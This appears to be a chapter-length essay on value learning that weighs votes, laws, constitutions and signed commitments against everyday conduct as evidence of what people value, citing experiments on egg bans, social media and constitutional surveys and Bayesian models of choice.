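Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, used similar data for a more direct test. If voters care about a ban's results, those who expect to pay more for it should support it less, whereas local egg prices should hardly matter if voters are merely expressing themselves. A simple comparison showed no relationship between a precinct's expected costs and its vote, but people who like premium food may both live near expensive cage-free eggs and support the ban, which would hide the effect. Woolley therefore looked at differences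 in cost that arose from how heavily supermarket chains stocked cage-free eggs in their other stores. Support was lower in precincts where the ban would cost more for this reason.

This is some of the best evidence that voters paid attention to consequences. It depends on the chains' stocking decisions being unrelated to local opinion about hens. That may not be quite true, because a chain can attract similar customers everywhere. An expressive voter might also use the ballot to complain about food prices.

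Woolley estimates that the typical voter would have paid about $20 a year for the ban, including about $17 for what it would achieve collectively. Purchases would reveal almost none of that $17. But Woolley acknowledges that the $17 includes any satisfaction people get from voting yes, so it is an upper bound on what the collective result is worth to them.

Voters in 2018 also had more reason to know what a ban would cost. Vukina and colleagues cite an estimate that the 2008 law had raised egg prices by about 22 percent, and voters could read in the official voter guide that prices would probably rise again. Yet the stricter ban won by almost the same margin as the first. This makes it less likely that voters overlooked the cost. They may still have been voting expressively, because a single vote was no more likely to decide the result than before.

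### A vote about cookies

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) used real food and money to test whether the same person would buy one way and vote another. Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

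In the control condition, about 80 percent of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. So the gap can't be due only to differences between the people who vote and the people who buy eggs.

Some participants may not have known what they were buying, just as Ben may have mistaken his can of anchovies for tuna. Their purchases would then be misleading. Paul and colleagues found qualified support for this explanation when they gave some participants clearer information about the eggs. But even then, Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. Vukina and colleagues add that the experiment gave some support to a bandwagon explanation, in which people vote to fit in once they learn what others are doing. Such a vote is better evidence of what the voter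 thinks other people want than of what the voter wants.

The experiment also compared groups of about five with groups of about fifty. In the example of the 100 shoppers, a ban that covers five people leaves each of them worse off by 0.90, while one that covers fifty leaves them no worse off, so the larger group should be more willing to vote for it. Expressive voting would produce the same difference for another reason. If the other members are equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result about 38 percent of the time in a group of 5 but only 11 percent of the time in a group of 51, so members of the larger group can vote for an ideal with less chance of changing the result.

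The gap was larger in the small groups, the opposite of what both explanations predict. Perhaps fifty cookies involve too few hens for the difference to matter to anyone, but that wouldn't explain why the smaller groups had the larger gap. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, the thesis behind the article, found no strong support for any explanation.

Lusk mentions one remaining possibility, that people have more public-spirited preferences when they vote than when they shop. If so, the shopper in the numerical example is unusual in having one consistent set of values, and a learner would need a normative assumption about which preferences count. When the ban left only the more expensive cookie available, between 22 and 43 percent of participants who had previously bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the condition.

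In an earlier survey, Lusk asked members of the public to explain the 2008 result. Of those who gave an explanation, 59 percent thought shoppers lacked information and 29 percent mentioned price. Hardly anyone suggested that one person's purchases make too little difference, or that shoppers wanted to buy cage-free eggs but repeatedly failed to do so. These answers give little support to either the collective explanation or akrasia, though people can act for reasons they don't name.

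### Leaving something for later players

Better evidence that people care about a collective result comes from a game in which protecting it means giving up a known amount. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had groups of five people, which they called generations, draw in turn from a pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group, but if it took more, all later groups got nothing. Later players couldn't reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player would take 20.

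When people decided individually, 68 percent took 10 or less, which was their fair share, but only 4 of 18 pools survived the first generation and none was left for the fourth. One person taking 20 ruins a pool if the other four take 10 each. If 68 percent of people take 10 or less, only about 15 percent of random groups of five will have no one who takes more.

A learner that saw only the empty pools would draw the cynical inference that these people didn't care about those who came after them. It could correct this mistake by looking at what each person took, without consulting any law. The egg example is different because even each shopper's own purchases don't show what she values.

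Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote on how much to take, and everyone received the median vote. All 20 pools survived every generation. Part of the reason is that a majority could now restrain the rest. If the share of people choosing 10 or less had stayed at 68 percent, about 81 percent of groups would have had at least three such votes out of five. But that share also rose to 88 percent, probably because some people will hold back only if others have to.

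In simulations based on the participants' decisions, only 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound three of the five players, compared with 84 percent when it bound everyone. So if people stop cooperating under a law that exempts some of their neighbors, a learner shouldn't conclude that they never valued the law's goal.

The game also helps to separate real concern from support that people express because it takes little sacrifice. Suppose that 88 percent of people vote for 10 and the rest vote for 20. One person's vote then decides the result only about 7 percent of the time, so voting for 10 instead of 20 lowers her payoff by about 0.7 units on average. Some people may therefore have voted for 10 only because they gave up so little by doing so. But most of the support for restraint evidently reflected real concern, because 68 percent of people gave up at least 10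 units for certain when there was no vote.

### Users who want everyone to leave

With eggs, a shopper who switches alone pays more and achieves little. With a social network, other people's choices can also make staying off it worse. A student may dislike Instagram but find it even worse to be the only one who misses her friends' posts.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect among American college students. They asked each user how much money he or she would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while others kept theirs. They then asked how much the user would need, or would pay, to have all participating students at their university deactivate, including the user.

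| Average answer or share | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment a user would make for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Payment a non-user would make for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |
| Users who were worse off because the platform existed | 64% | 48% |

If we take the averages at face value and set the value of four weeks without TikTok on campus at $0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$28 to the average user, and being the only one to leave is worth −$87. The user is therefore $59 better off staying. A learner that observed only this choice would infer that TikTok benefits the average user by $59, even though that user would rather nobody had it.

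Kleinberg and colleagues attributed unwanted time online to an impulsive part of the user, but Bursztyn and colleagues show that people can be trapped without any lack of self-control. In their study, 93 percent of TikTok users placed a positive value on keeping their accounts while others stayed on the platform. This suggests that temptation was not the main problem for most of these students, because someone who knew she was using TikTok against her own judgment might have been glad to deactivate her account without being paid.

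The answers were also more than expressions of disapproval, because real payments were at stake and the researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45 percent. Other students who answered the same questions about navigation apps wanted to keep them, so the results don't reflect a general wish to denounce technology.

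The figures probably overstate how many users feel trapped, because only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and many who declined said they didn't want to be without their accounts. In the 2024 version of the paper, the average amount users would pay for everyone to leave fell to $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram, and the share of users who were worse off fell to 60 and 46 percent. But the version published in 2025 still concludes that the platforms make students worse off on balance.

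Similar traps may exist for other products. In a separate survey in the 2023 paper, 44 percent of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25 product markets and found that harm to people who don't use a product is common. These survey answers had no consequences for respondents, so they are weaker evidence than the choices about TikTok and Instagram.

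To infer why someone voted for a ban, a learner could look for a similar choice that could cost the voter money. Suppose the 100 egg shoppers could sign a contract to switch, which would take effect only if all of them signed. A shopper who values the hens' lives enough would sign, since the contract gives her the same gain of 1 as the ban. A shopper who only enjoys voting for hens would have reason to refuse, because her signature could raise the price of her eggs.

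## How well laws and constitutions reflect what people value

Californians voted directly on cages for hens, but voters seldom decide on laws themselves. Legislators, drafting committees and judges write most laws, so a value learner that studied the law would mostly be studying their work. Several scholars think AI systems should learn from the law anyway. If the law is a good record of what people value, it matters less whether a society can bind itself as Ulysses did.

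### Proposals to learn values from law

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, starts from the problem that nobody can specify in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation an AI system might meet, a problem that legislators and people who sign contracts also have. Legal systems cope by having one group write general directives and another interpret them in circumstances the writers did not foresee. Nay wants AI systems to learn these methods of interpretation and to use public law as a record of what a society values.

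Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held power, but calls it "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed." The alternative sources of values are surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers. Nay argues that none of these has an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences, whereas a court can settle a dispute about the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* similarly objects that most current methods train systems to follow a company's own policies or satisfy individual users' revealed preferences.

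Court opinions are useful for value learning because they describe a situation, what someone did, and whether the law allowed it, usually with reasons. Many concern fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone such as an investment adviser to act in a client's interest. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) tested models on questions about this duty drawn from court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78 percent correctly, while a model from 2020 answered 27 percent correctly, which was worse than guessing. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict a court's ruling, not whether people value what the court protects.

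Nay restated the argument in 2025, in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, and added the condition that only humans should make law. If AI systems wrote statutes, later systems that learned from those statutes would no longer be learning human views.

Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, compares law with methods that learn values through observation or training. Johnston considers the evidence for those methods preliminary and weak, and points out that legal systems have stabilized societies throughout history. Law is also a "white box" that anyone can read, whereas nobody can directly see what a person or an AI system wants. But this history shows that laws help people live together, and laws could do that without accurately recording people's values. Johnston also says that democratic law represents an ethical consensus rather than individual values.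 The smoker's assistant could therefore learn from the town's ban what her neighbors agreed to prohibit, but not whether she wants to quit.

When an AI serves an individual, law may be more helpful as a source of methods for interpreting instructions. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that earlier scholars treated law as an umpire that penalizes bad AI behavior and neglected its potential as a coach. In Boeglin's example, someone asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, but equally good rooms in neighboring Indianapolis cost much less. Lawyers have long had to interpret instructions that did not anticipate the circumstances, and they consider the wording, the person's past dealings and what is customary. Agency law also implies that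 ChatGPT should not choose a hotel because that hotel pays OpenAI a higher commission.

These methods could be good even if statutes are poor evidence of values. But they don't favor commitments over conduct, because Boeglin would have the assistant consider the user's past bookings, among other things.

Learning from law also requires a theory of how to interpret it. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo compares language models to judges, who extend the pattern of earlier rulings to new cases much as a model extends patterns in its training data. When several extensions fit the earlier rulings equally well, a judge has to choose among them on other grounds, such as justice or good policy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best explain and justify existing law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasizes analogies between cases, because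 people often agree on an outcome without agreeing on a theory. Caputo uses Dworkin's approach to examine how models are trained on written principles, and Sunstein's to examine methods that give models a collection of decided cases.

Suppose the smoker's town has to decide whether its ban covers electronic cigarettes. A learner that follows Dworkin would ask what principle lies behind the ban. It might be that bystanders are entitled to clean air, or that smokers need protection from their own habit. Both principles fit the text, but only the second gives the smoker's assistant a reason to stop ordering cigarettes that she smokes at home. A learner that follows Sunstein would ask whether vaping is more like smoking or more like chewing nicotine gum, and might never need to identify the principle. Choosing between these approaches is a normative assumption, so a learner that reads laws instead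 of purchases still needs one.

### Learning from a law and obeying it

An AI system can obey a law without learning anything about people's values from it. If a town bans smoking in some places, an assistant that merely obeys the ban won't book a smoker a table in one of them so that she can smoke. An assistant that learns from the ban might also infer that her neighbors dislike smoke, and suggest that she sit downwind of them on a terrace where smoking is still legal. A system can also learn from a law it would never help enforce, as a historian can learn from a dictator's decrees what he wanted.

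Nay calls the use of law as information "Law Informs Code" and the enforcement of law on AI systems "Law Governs Code." The reasons for each differ. People benefit when everyone drives on the same side of the road, so a driverless car should obey that rule even though the rule is no evidence that anyone prefers the right side to the left. A system should treat a law as evidence of values only if the law accurately reflects what people value, however useful it is to obey.

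Understanding a law also doesn't make an AI system care about what the law protects. Critics of Nay's proposal in online forums argued that a highly capable system would understand democratic law anyway, and that the hard part is getting it to act on that understanding. A commenter on the forum version of *A Case for AI Safety via Law* similarly points out that the proposal needs another way to instill law-abiding values. These objections concern how to control AI systems, so they don't count against law as evidence of human values.

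### Unjust power and the law's silence

Other forum critics did question the evidence. One argued that unjust power distorts legal systems, as when a government denies some people the vote, and that there is no widely accepted way to check whether a law is right. Laws on abortion and contraception, for example, differ between countries and states. The critic added that an advanced AI system could form its own view of human values from much wider evidence, including fiction and direct observation as well as law.

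Nay replied that no other process for combining people's values would win enough acceptance. The next best source would be ethics, but people disagree about which ethical theory to adopt and have no agreed way to choose one. This is a good argument against letting a company pick an ethical theory and impose it on everyone. It is weaker as an argument about evidence, because a learner can use more than one source. It can learn about people's values from novels and surveys without treating them as authorities on what anyone may do.

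Another objection is that liberal democracies use law mainly to set limits within which individuals and communities can pursue their own values. Lying to a friend or making a child cry is usually legal, but most people care about not doing these things. Nay accepts that AI systems will need ethics where the law is prejudiced or doesn't address an issue, and adds that what the law leaves out is itself useful information.

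The absence of a law is hard to interpret because it can have many explanations. Legislators may leave lying to friends legal because they think it harmless, because courts could not enforce a ban, or because they don't want the police listening to private conversations. In the last case, a learner could wrongly infer that people don't care about honesty, when the law is actually evidence that they value privacy. A law that protects a choice, such as the choice of a religion, is evidence that people value having the choice, but not evidence of which option they prefer.

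### Comparing constitutions with surveys

If constitutions express a people's values, a country's constitution should be more likely to protect something when its people care more about it. Versteeg, in *Unpopular Constitutionalism* (2014), tested this for twelve provisions, including the right to strike, protection of the environment and protection of the unborn. She compared the constitutions of ninety countries between 1981 and 2010 with nearly half a million survey responses about people's values. She measured support for environmental protection, for example, with a question about whether people would accept higher taxes to prevent pollution.

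Some of the mismatches as of 2010 were extreme.

| Country | Provision | In the constitution? | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Right to strike | Yes | 4% would join a legal strike |
| United Kingdom | Right to strike | No | Almost 100% would join one |
| Lithuania | Healthy environment | Yes | 23% would pay more tax for it |
| Dominican Republic | Healthy environment | No | 86% would pay more tax for it |
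| South Africa | Equality regardless of sexual orientation | Yes | 82% considered homosexuality unacceptable |
| Netherlands | Equality regardless of sexual orientation | No | 22% considered it unacceptable |

Versteeg then ran a separate statistical test for each provision, adjusting for wealth, democracy, region, legal tradition and the length of the constitution. Popular values predicted only the protection of the unborn, and that result met only a lenient standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten. If the twelve tests were independent and values had no effect on any provision, at least one test would meet this standard about 72 percent of the time. Legal tradition was often a better predictor. For instance, countries with English-style common law were less likely to guarantee a right to work or to strike.

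A clause in a constitution therefore gives a value learner almost no evidence of how a country's people differ from others. If constitutions protect the right to strike about as often where people would strike as where they would not, finding the clause should not change the learner's estimate of whether people there would strike. A missing clause can be just as uninformative. In every country whose constitution did not protect marriage, more than half of people still thought marriage was not outdated.

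Versteeg also scored how well each constitution matched its people's values. The score for each provision is the percentage of people who hold the corresponding value if the constitution includes the provision, and the percentage who don't if it omits it. South Africa scored 93 for the right to work and 18 for the right to strike, and averaged 36 over all twelve provisions. The average was 32 in Singapore, 45 in the United States and 76 in Ethiopia. In 44 percent of countries, it was no higher than about 50. Deciding each provision by coin toss would give a score of 50 on average, whatever people valued, so most constitutions did not do much better than chance.

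### What the survey comparison can and cannot show

Versteeg's comparison depends partly on treating personal attitudes as attitudes toward rights. A Moroccan who would never strike may still want other people to be free to do so, and a South African who disapproves of homosexuality may oppose firing someone for it. To examine this, Versteeg asked 1,029 people in eleven countries, about half of them Americans, what they valued and what they wanted in their constitution. For most provisions, at least 80 percent of those who held a value also wanted the constitution to protect it. The right to rest was an exception, at 54 percent.

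These answers show that people who hold a value usually want it in the constitution, but people who don't hold it may want it there too. Among the Americans in the survey, 83 percent were willing to join a lawful demonstration, while 92 percent wanted a right to assemble. Ninety percent valued leisure highly, but only 35 percent wanted a constitutional right to it. A learner that inferred people's views on rights from their personal values would therefore underestimate support for some rights and overestimate it for others.

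The correction was small for the United States, however. When Versteeg scored the US Constitution by what these Americans wanted in it instead of what they personally valued, its score rose from 44 to 48. It rose further, to 60, when she counted three rights that the text does not mention but the Supreme Court had arguably recognized. This suggests that court rulings can reflect current values better than an old text. Her main result therefore counts less against Nay's proposal, which relies on statutes, regulations and court opinions as well as constitutions.

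Some of the tests also involved rare provisions. Only 4 percent of the world's constitutions guaranteed equality regardless of sexual orientation in 2010, so a real connection with popular values would have been hard to detect. The weak results for common provisions, such as the right to strike and environmental protection, are more persuasive evidence of a weak connection.

### Why constitutions differ from popular values

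Versteeg attributes the mismatch to how people write constitutions. Small groups of experts usually write the draft, often with advice from international organizations. South Sudan's drafters in 2011, for example, had help from foreign consultants, including an American law firm. Most countries don't put the draft to a popular vote. The experts want a document that works, so they borrow provisions other countries have tried. They also want to protect rights that international treaties treat as universal, whether or not a local majority supports them.

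Earlier work by Versteeg and the legal scholar David Law suggests that constitutions are standardized. They found that two features account for 90 percent of the variation among constitutions, namely how many rights a constitution includes and whether it leans toward limiting the state or giving it duties. A learner that knows both features of a country's constitution will gain little from reading the individual clauses.

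A constitution that reflects popular values more closely can be worse for minorities. Hungary's 2011 constitution protects fetuses from conception and reserves marriage for a man and a woman. Most Hungarians reportedly held these values, but the Council of Europe and the United States criticized the document for failing to protect rights adequately. South Africa's drafters protected gay people against the opinion of 88 percent of the population. A learner meant to infer what most South Africans thought in 1996 should ignore that clause. A designer who thinks the drafters were right has a reason to give the clause authority, but that reason is a moral view about how to treat minorities, not evidence of what South Africans valued.

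A learner also can't assume that people who approve of a constitution endorse its contents. In *The Contours of Constitutional Approval*, Stephanopoulos and Versteeg (2016) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about the federal constitution and their state's constitution. People thought highly of both, but their approval didn't depend on whether the provisions matched their own preferences. Approval was higher among people who knew the constitution better and were proud of their country or state.

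### Promises that governments do not keep

A constitution can also promise things its government never delivers. According to Versteeg, she and Law found in 2013 that a substantial portion of the world's constitutions were shams in this sense, with Eritrea's among the worst. Chad's constitution promised free education for everyone, but only a third of the population could read. Afghanistan's promised universal health care, though the country had the world's lowest life expectancy.

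These governments may have wanted schools and hospitals that they could not afford, just as the smokers who forfeited their deposits may have wanted to quit. A learner that judged values by conduct would miss this, but it could focus on promises that cost little to keep. Any government can afford to stop jailing its critics, so breaking a promise of free speech is better evidence of insincerity than failing to provide health care.

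A constitution's promise of free speech comes from the government, whether or not it is sincere. Eritreans may value free speech highly because they don't have it. Even an insincere promise may be evidence of what they value, since a ruler who wants to look good has to guess what people admire. But the ruler may be trying to impress foreign donors rather than citizens.

In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that promising more rights may make governments less likely to respect them. A government lacks the resources to fulfill every right on a long list, and the rights also conflict, so it can violate one in the name of another. In Russia, whose 1993 constitution has an unusually long list of rights, Vladimir Putin's government has cited the protection of children and religious freedom to justify restricting speech.

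Chilton and Versteeg studied 96 new constitutions adopted between 1946 and 2018. Countries whose new constitutions were in the top quarter for number of rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on respect for human rights than the other countries. They could not establish that the extra rights caused this, since people with abusive governments may demand longer lists of rights.

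Chilton and Versteeg also surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before a 2022 referendum on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Respondents didn't think adding rights would weaken the protection of other rights. A majority planned to reject the draft, but they still said more rights are better. If people think adding a right requires no trade-off, their support for it is weak evidence of what they would give up for it. A long list also hides priorities. When a constitution puts the ban on torture next to a right to locally produced food, a learner can't tell from the text which one people would sooner do without.

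### Voters who misjudge a policy

Even when people care about a law's results and vote accordingly, they may misjudge them. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster showed this in a laboratory experiment reported in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (2018). Participants voted on rules for games in which each player could gain by acting selfishly. A majority voted against policies that had direct costs but would have left everyone better off by changing how people played.

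An invented example shows how the mistake arises. Two neighbors can each dump their waste in a shared pond or haul it away. The town proposes a fee of 4 for dumping and 1 for hauling.

| What the neighbors do | Payoffs without the fee | Payoffs with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Both haul | 6 each | 5 each |
| One dumps, the other hauls | 8 for the dumper, 1 for the hauler | 4 for the dumper, 0 for the hauler |
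| Both dump | 3 each | −1 each |

Without the fee, each neighbor does better by dumping, whatever the other does, so both dump and get a payoff of 3. With the fee, each does better by hauling, so both haul and get 5. But a voter who expects everyone to keep dumping will think the fee lowers her payoff from 3 to −1, so she will vote against it.

She is mistaken about how her neighbor would behave, but a learner that took her vote at face value would conclude that she doesn't mind a dirty pond, or minds it less than the fee. The experimenters found that participants underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behavior, and that this affected how they voted. A vote is ambiguous in the same way as Ben's can of anchovies, so a learner would need to know what voters believed before it could infer what they valued.

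### What a ban reveals

A ban is evidence both that people object to an act and that people commit it, since legislators rarely forbid something nobody does. Suppose a learner knows nothing about an act, so it gives equal probability to the four combinations in this table. Each percentage is the chance that a legislature would ban the act in that case.

| | Most people object to the act | Most people tolerate it |
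|---|---|---|
| The act is common | 60% | 2% |
| The act is rare | 5% | 1% |

Finding a ban raises the learner's probability that most people object to the act from 50 to about 96 percent, and its probability that the act is common from 50 to about 91 percent. A defender of commitments could therefore cite the statute as evidence that people object to the act, and a cynic could cite it as evidence that they commit it. Finding no ban lowers the probability that most people object only to about 41 percent, because an act may go unbanned when people object to it so strongly that hardly anyone commits it.

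The laws of American slavery show that it also matters who objects to an act and who commits it. Before the Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. A federal law of 1850 set fines and up to six months in prison for anyone who helped them escape. A learner that took these laws to express society's values would conclude that Americans objected to literacy and escape. But legislators had a reason to pass them only because enslaved people wanted to read and be free, and because some free people would take risks to help them. The laws are therefore also evidence of what people were doing, and so of the values of those who broke them.

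Laws upholding slavery are a hard case for the idea that harsh enforcement and long duration make a law better evidence of what people value. Slaveholding states enforced these laws harshly and kept them for generations, yet in some places the laws did not represent even a local majority. In 1860, about 57 percent of the people in South Carolina were enslaved, and none of them could vote.

Nay could answer that the target is democratically endorsed law, which excludes the laws of slave states. Johnston similarly says that law should reflect the agreement of a significant majority of the people it affects. This answer works, but a learner would need information about who counts as a member of the society, which it could not get from the laws themselves. A system trained on the statutes of South Carolina in 1850 would have learned that enslaved people were property. To reject those statutes,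 it would have needed other evidence, such as escapes by enslaved people, or a normative assumption that everyone's values count. The problem remains today because children and many immigrants have no vote on laws that affect them.

### Which laws are more informative

Several features might make a law better evidence of what people value, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Feature | Why it might help | Evidence |
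|---|---|---|
| Recent adoption or amendment | People's values have had less time to change | Versteeg found that younger constitutions matched popular values better |
| Democratic government | Leaders need votes | Versteeg found no better match in more democratic countries |
| Approval by referendum | Citizens can reject what they dislike | Versteeg found no better match |
| Enforcement | A promise that nobody keeps may be for show | Unclear |
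| Cost to its makers | People give something up for it | Indirect evidence from votes on eggs |
| Survival through changes of power | Opponents could have repealed it | An argument without a direct test |

The result for referendums is surprising, but citizens usually have to accept or reject a whole constitution at once. A voter who likes the new parliament but dislikes the clause on strikes may still vote yes, so her vote is weak evidence of her view on strikes. A referendum on a single question, such as cages for hens, avoids this problem. The result for democracy does not show that the franchise is unimportant, because Versteeg used a general score for how democratic a country was and did not compare laws made before and after excluded groups won the vote. The case for a broad franchise rests mainly on examples such as slavery.

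Versteeg writes that constitutions match popular values better where governments keep fewer of their constitutional promises, and suggests that such constitutions express hopes for the future. But the labels in her results table imply the opposite relationship, so a learner should not rely on this finding. If her description is correct, people may put into constitutions what they want but don't yet have, and a learner that ignored unenforced clauses would discard some of the best evidence of their hopes.

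Woolley found that California's egg law won less support where it would raise prices more. A yes vote from a precinct that expected large price increases is therefore better evidence of concern for hens than one from a precinct that expected small ones. But a law's burden is evidence of what its makers value only if it falls on them. Slaveholders' laws imposed enormous burdens, mostly on people who had no say in them.

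How much a law's survival through changes of power shows about people's values also depends on who can gain power, and enslaved people could not. The town's smoking ban would be stronger evidence if smokers and their allies won a majority on the council and kept the ban. Even then, the learner would have to rule out that the new council left the ban in place only because it was busy with other things.

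## How much weight a value learner should give each kind of evidence

A learner can compare the smoker's shopping log, her contract and her vote by their likelihood ratios, the factors by which each shifts the odds that she values quitting. Neither contracts nor conduct have a fixed ratio, so the learner has to work out each one from a model of how people come to sign, vote and smoke.

### Treating every signal as a choice

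Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one model for many kinds of signal. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options for her. A "grounding function" links each option to the outcomes that would follow from it. The person usually picks an option with good outcomes, but not always:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))])

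Here C is the set of options, c is the one she chose, r is her reward function and ψ is the grounding function. E averages over the possible outcomes when an option could lead to several, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. As in the ordinary Boltzmann model, β measures how reliably she picks the better option.

If a person switches off a robot when she could have left it alone, the robot can infer that she preferred it standing still to whatever it was about to do. The options she passed over also matter when she gives instructions. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water," but someone who wanted it to stay put would probably have said so. The state of a room can also be evidence. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and nobody has walked on it, people have presumably been avoiding it.

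Researchers still use the model. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. When a person gives several signals that are independent given her reward function, the learner multiplies the signals' probabilities.

### Why giving up an option looks like a mistake

A contract to quit is a choice among sets of options, because it determines what the smoker can choose later. Jeon and colleagues have a formula for such choices, which they call "meta-choice." They developed it for people deciding what kind of feedback to give a robot. A set of options is worth the average reward of what the person will go on to choose from it, including her mistakes. If Vᵢ is the value of set Cᵢ, then

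P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the sets on offer and β₀ measures how reliably she chooses among them.

We can apply this to the smoker who gives in to 95 cravings out of 100. If β is 1, smoking is worth about 2.94 more to her than abstaining. If abstaining is worth 0, keeping both options is worth 0.95 × 2.94, or about 2.8. If we assume for simplicity that the contract removes the option to smoke, signing it is worth 0. Her chance of signing is then only 6 percent if β₀ is also 1, and it approaches zero as β₀ grows. She would even do slightly better to sign a contract to smoke at every craving, because in the model the five cravings she resists are mistakes.

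The same thing happens with any two options, because in this model the option a person takes more often always has the higher reward. Ruling it out therefore makes her worse off on average. Self-binding can make sense for someone who smokes at only 5 cravings out of 100 and wants to prevent those slips, but the model can explain a heavy smoker's signature only as noise.

Any other explanation requires the learner to give her two reward functions, one that guides her when a pack is at hand and one that she uses to judge smoking in January. Suppose smoking is worth 2.94 by the first and −2 by the second. She still gives in to 95 of 100 cravings, but in January she values keeping both options at 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9, so she has an 87 percent chance of signing. If the learner then treats the January figure as what she values, it makes a normative assumption.

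People sign much less often than that, and some sign for no good reason. Jeon and colleagues simulated what happens when people don't compare their sets of options. A robot was heading for a goal near some lava, and a person could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava. A robot that considered why the person had switched it off rather than corrected it became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated people picked between the two kinds of feedback at random, a robot that assumed they had chosen deliberately made much larger errors. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who are poor at such choices. The gym members who signed contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less may be such people.

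### The smoker's evidence in numbers

Suppose the learner starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the smoker values quitting and that she doesn't. Wanting to quit may barely change what she does on an ordinary day, so the two hypotheses make similar predictions about her smoking. Their predictions about whether she would sign the contract differ much more. The probabilities in this table are invented.

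| Evidence | Probability if she values quitting | Probability if she doesn't | Which hypothesis it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking on one day | 0.90 | 0.95 | Doesn't value quitting, 1.06 to 1 |
| Smoking on 30 days in a row | 0.042 | 0.215 | Doesn't value quitting, 5 to 1 |
| Signing, if few people sign by mistake | 0.20 | 0.02 | Values quitting, 10 to 1 |
| Signing, if many people sign by mistake | 0.20 | 0.10 | Values quitting, 2 to 1 |

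If few people sign by mistake, the contract is stronger evidence than the 30 days of smoking, and the probability that she values quitting is about 66 percent.

Now suppose a pushy salesman sold the contracts and 10 percent of contented smokers signed one. The odds reverse to about 2.5 to 1 against her valuing quitting, which means the probability that she values it is about 28 percent. Her behavior is the same in both cases, and only the learner's estimate of how other people behave has changed. The weaker figure may be realistic for a cheap contract, since a signature in the Philippine smoking study also roughly doubled the odds that a smoker wanted to stop.

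Always ranking contracts above conduct, or conduct above contracts, would get some of these cases wrong. If each day counts separately, 43 days of smoking outweigh even the stronger contract. Conduct can also support the contract. A smoke-free day has a probability of 0.10 if she values quitting and 0.05 if she doesn't, so it favors quitting by 2 to 1. Two smoke-free days in 30 would almost cancel the evidence from the 28 days of smoking, and a learner that ignored her conduct would miss them.

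However, the days probably aren't independent evidence. Yesterday's cigarettes help cause today's craving, so the learner gets less information from the thirtieth day than from the first. If 30 days carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, they would favor the second hypothesis by just 1.7 to 1, and combining them with even the weaker contract would slightly favor quitting. Commitments can also overlap. If the smoker's sister talked her into both the contract and the vote, the learner shouldn't multiply their ratios as if they were separate decisions.

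### How reliable to assume people are

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied how a learner should set β for different kinds of evidence. Researchers often use the same β for every kind, although people may find it much harder to demonstrate a task than to judge which of two attempts is better. In simulations, setting β too high, which overestimates people's reliability, did serious harm, while setting it too low did much less.

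We can see why by imagining a woman who mistakenly signs a contract that leaves her 3 units worse off. The learner compares the true hypothesis that the contract leaves her 3 units worse off with the false one that it leaves her 3 units better off.

| Assumed β | Odds by which her signature favors the false hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 3 | 8,100 to 1 |

If β is set too low, a little more evidence can correct the error, but if it is set too high, the learner may never recover. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate. This advice applies to both sides of the dispute, because someone who treats every signed contract as a considered judgment assumes a high β for contracts, and a cynic who treats every cigarette purchase as a considered choice assumes a high β for conduct.

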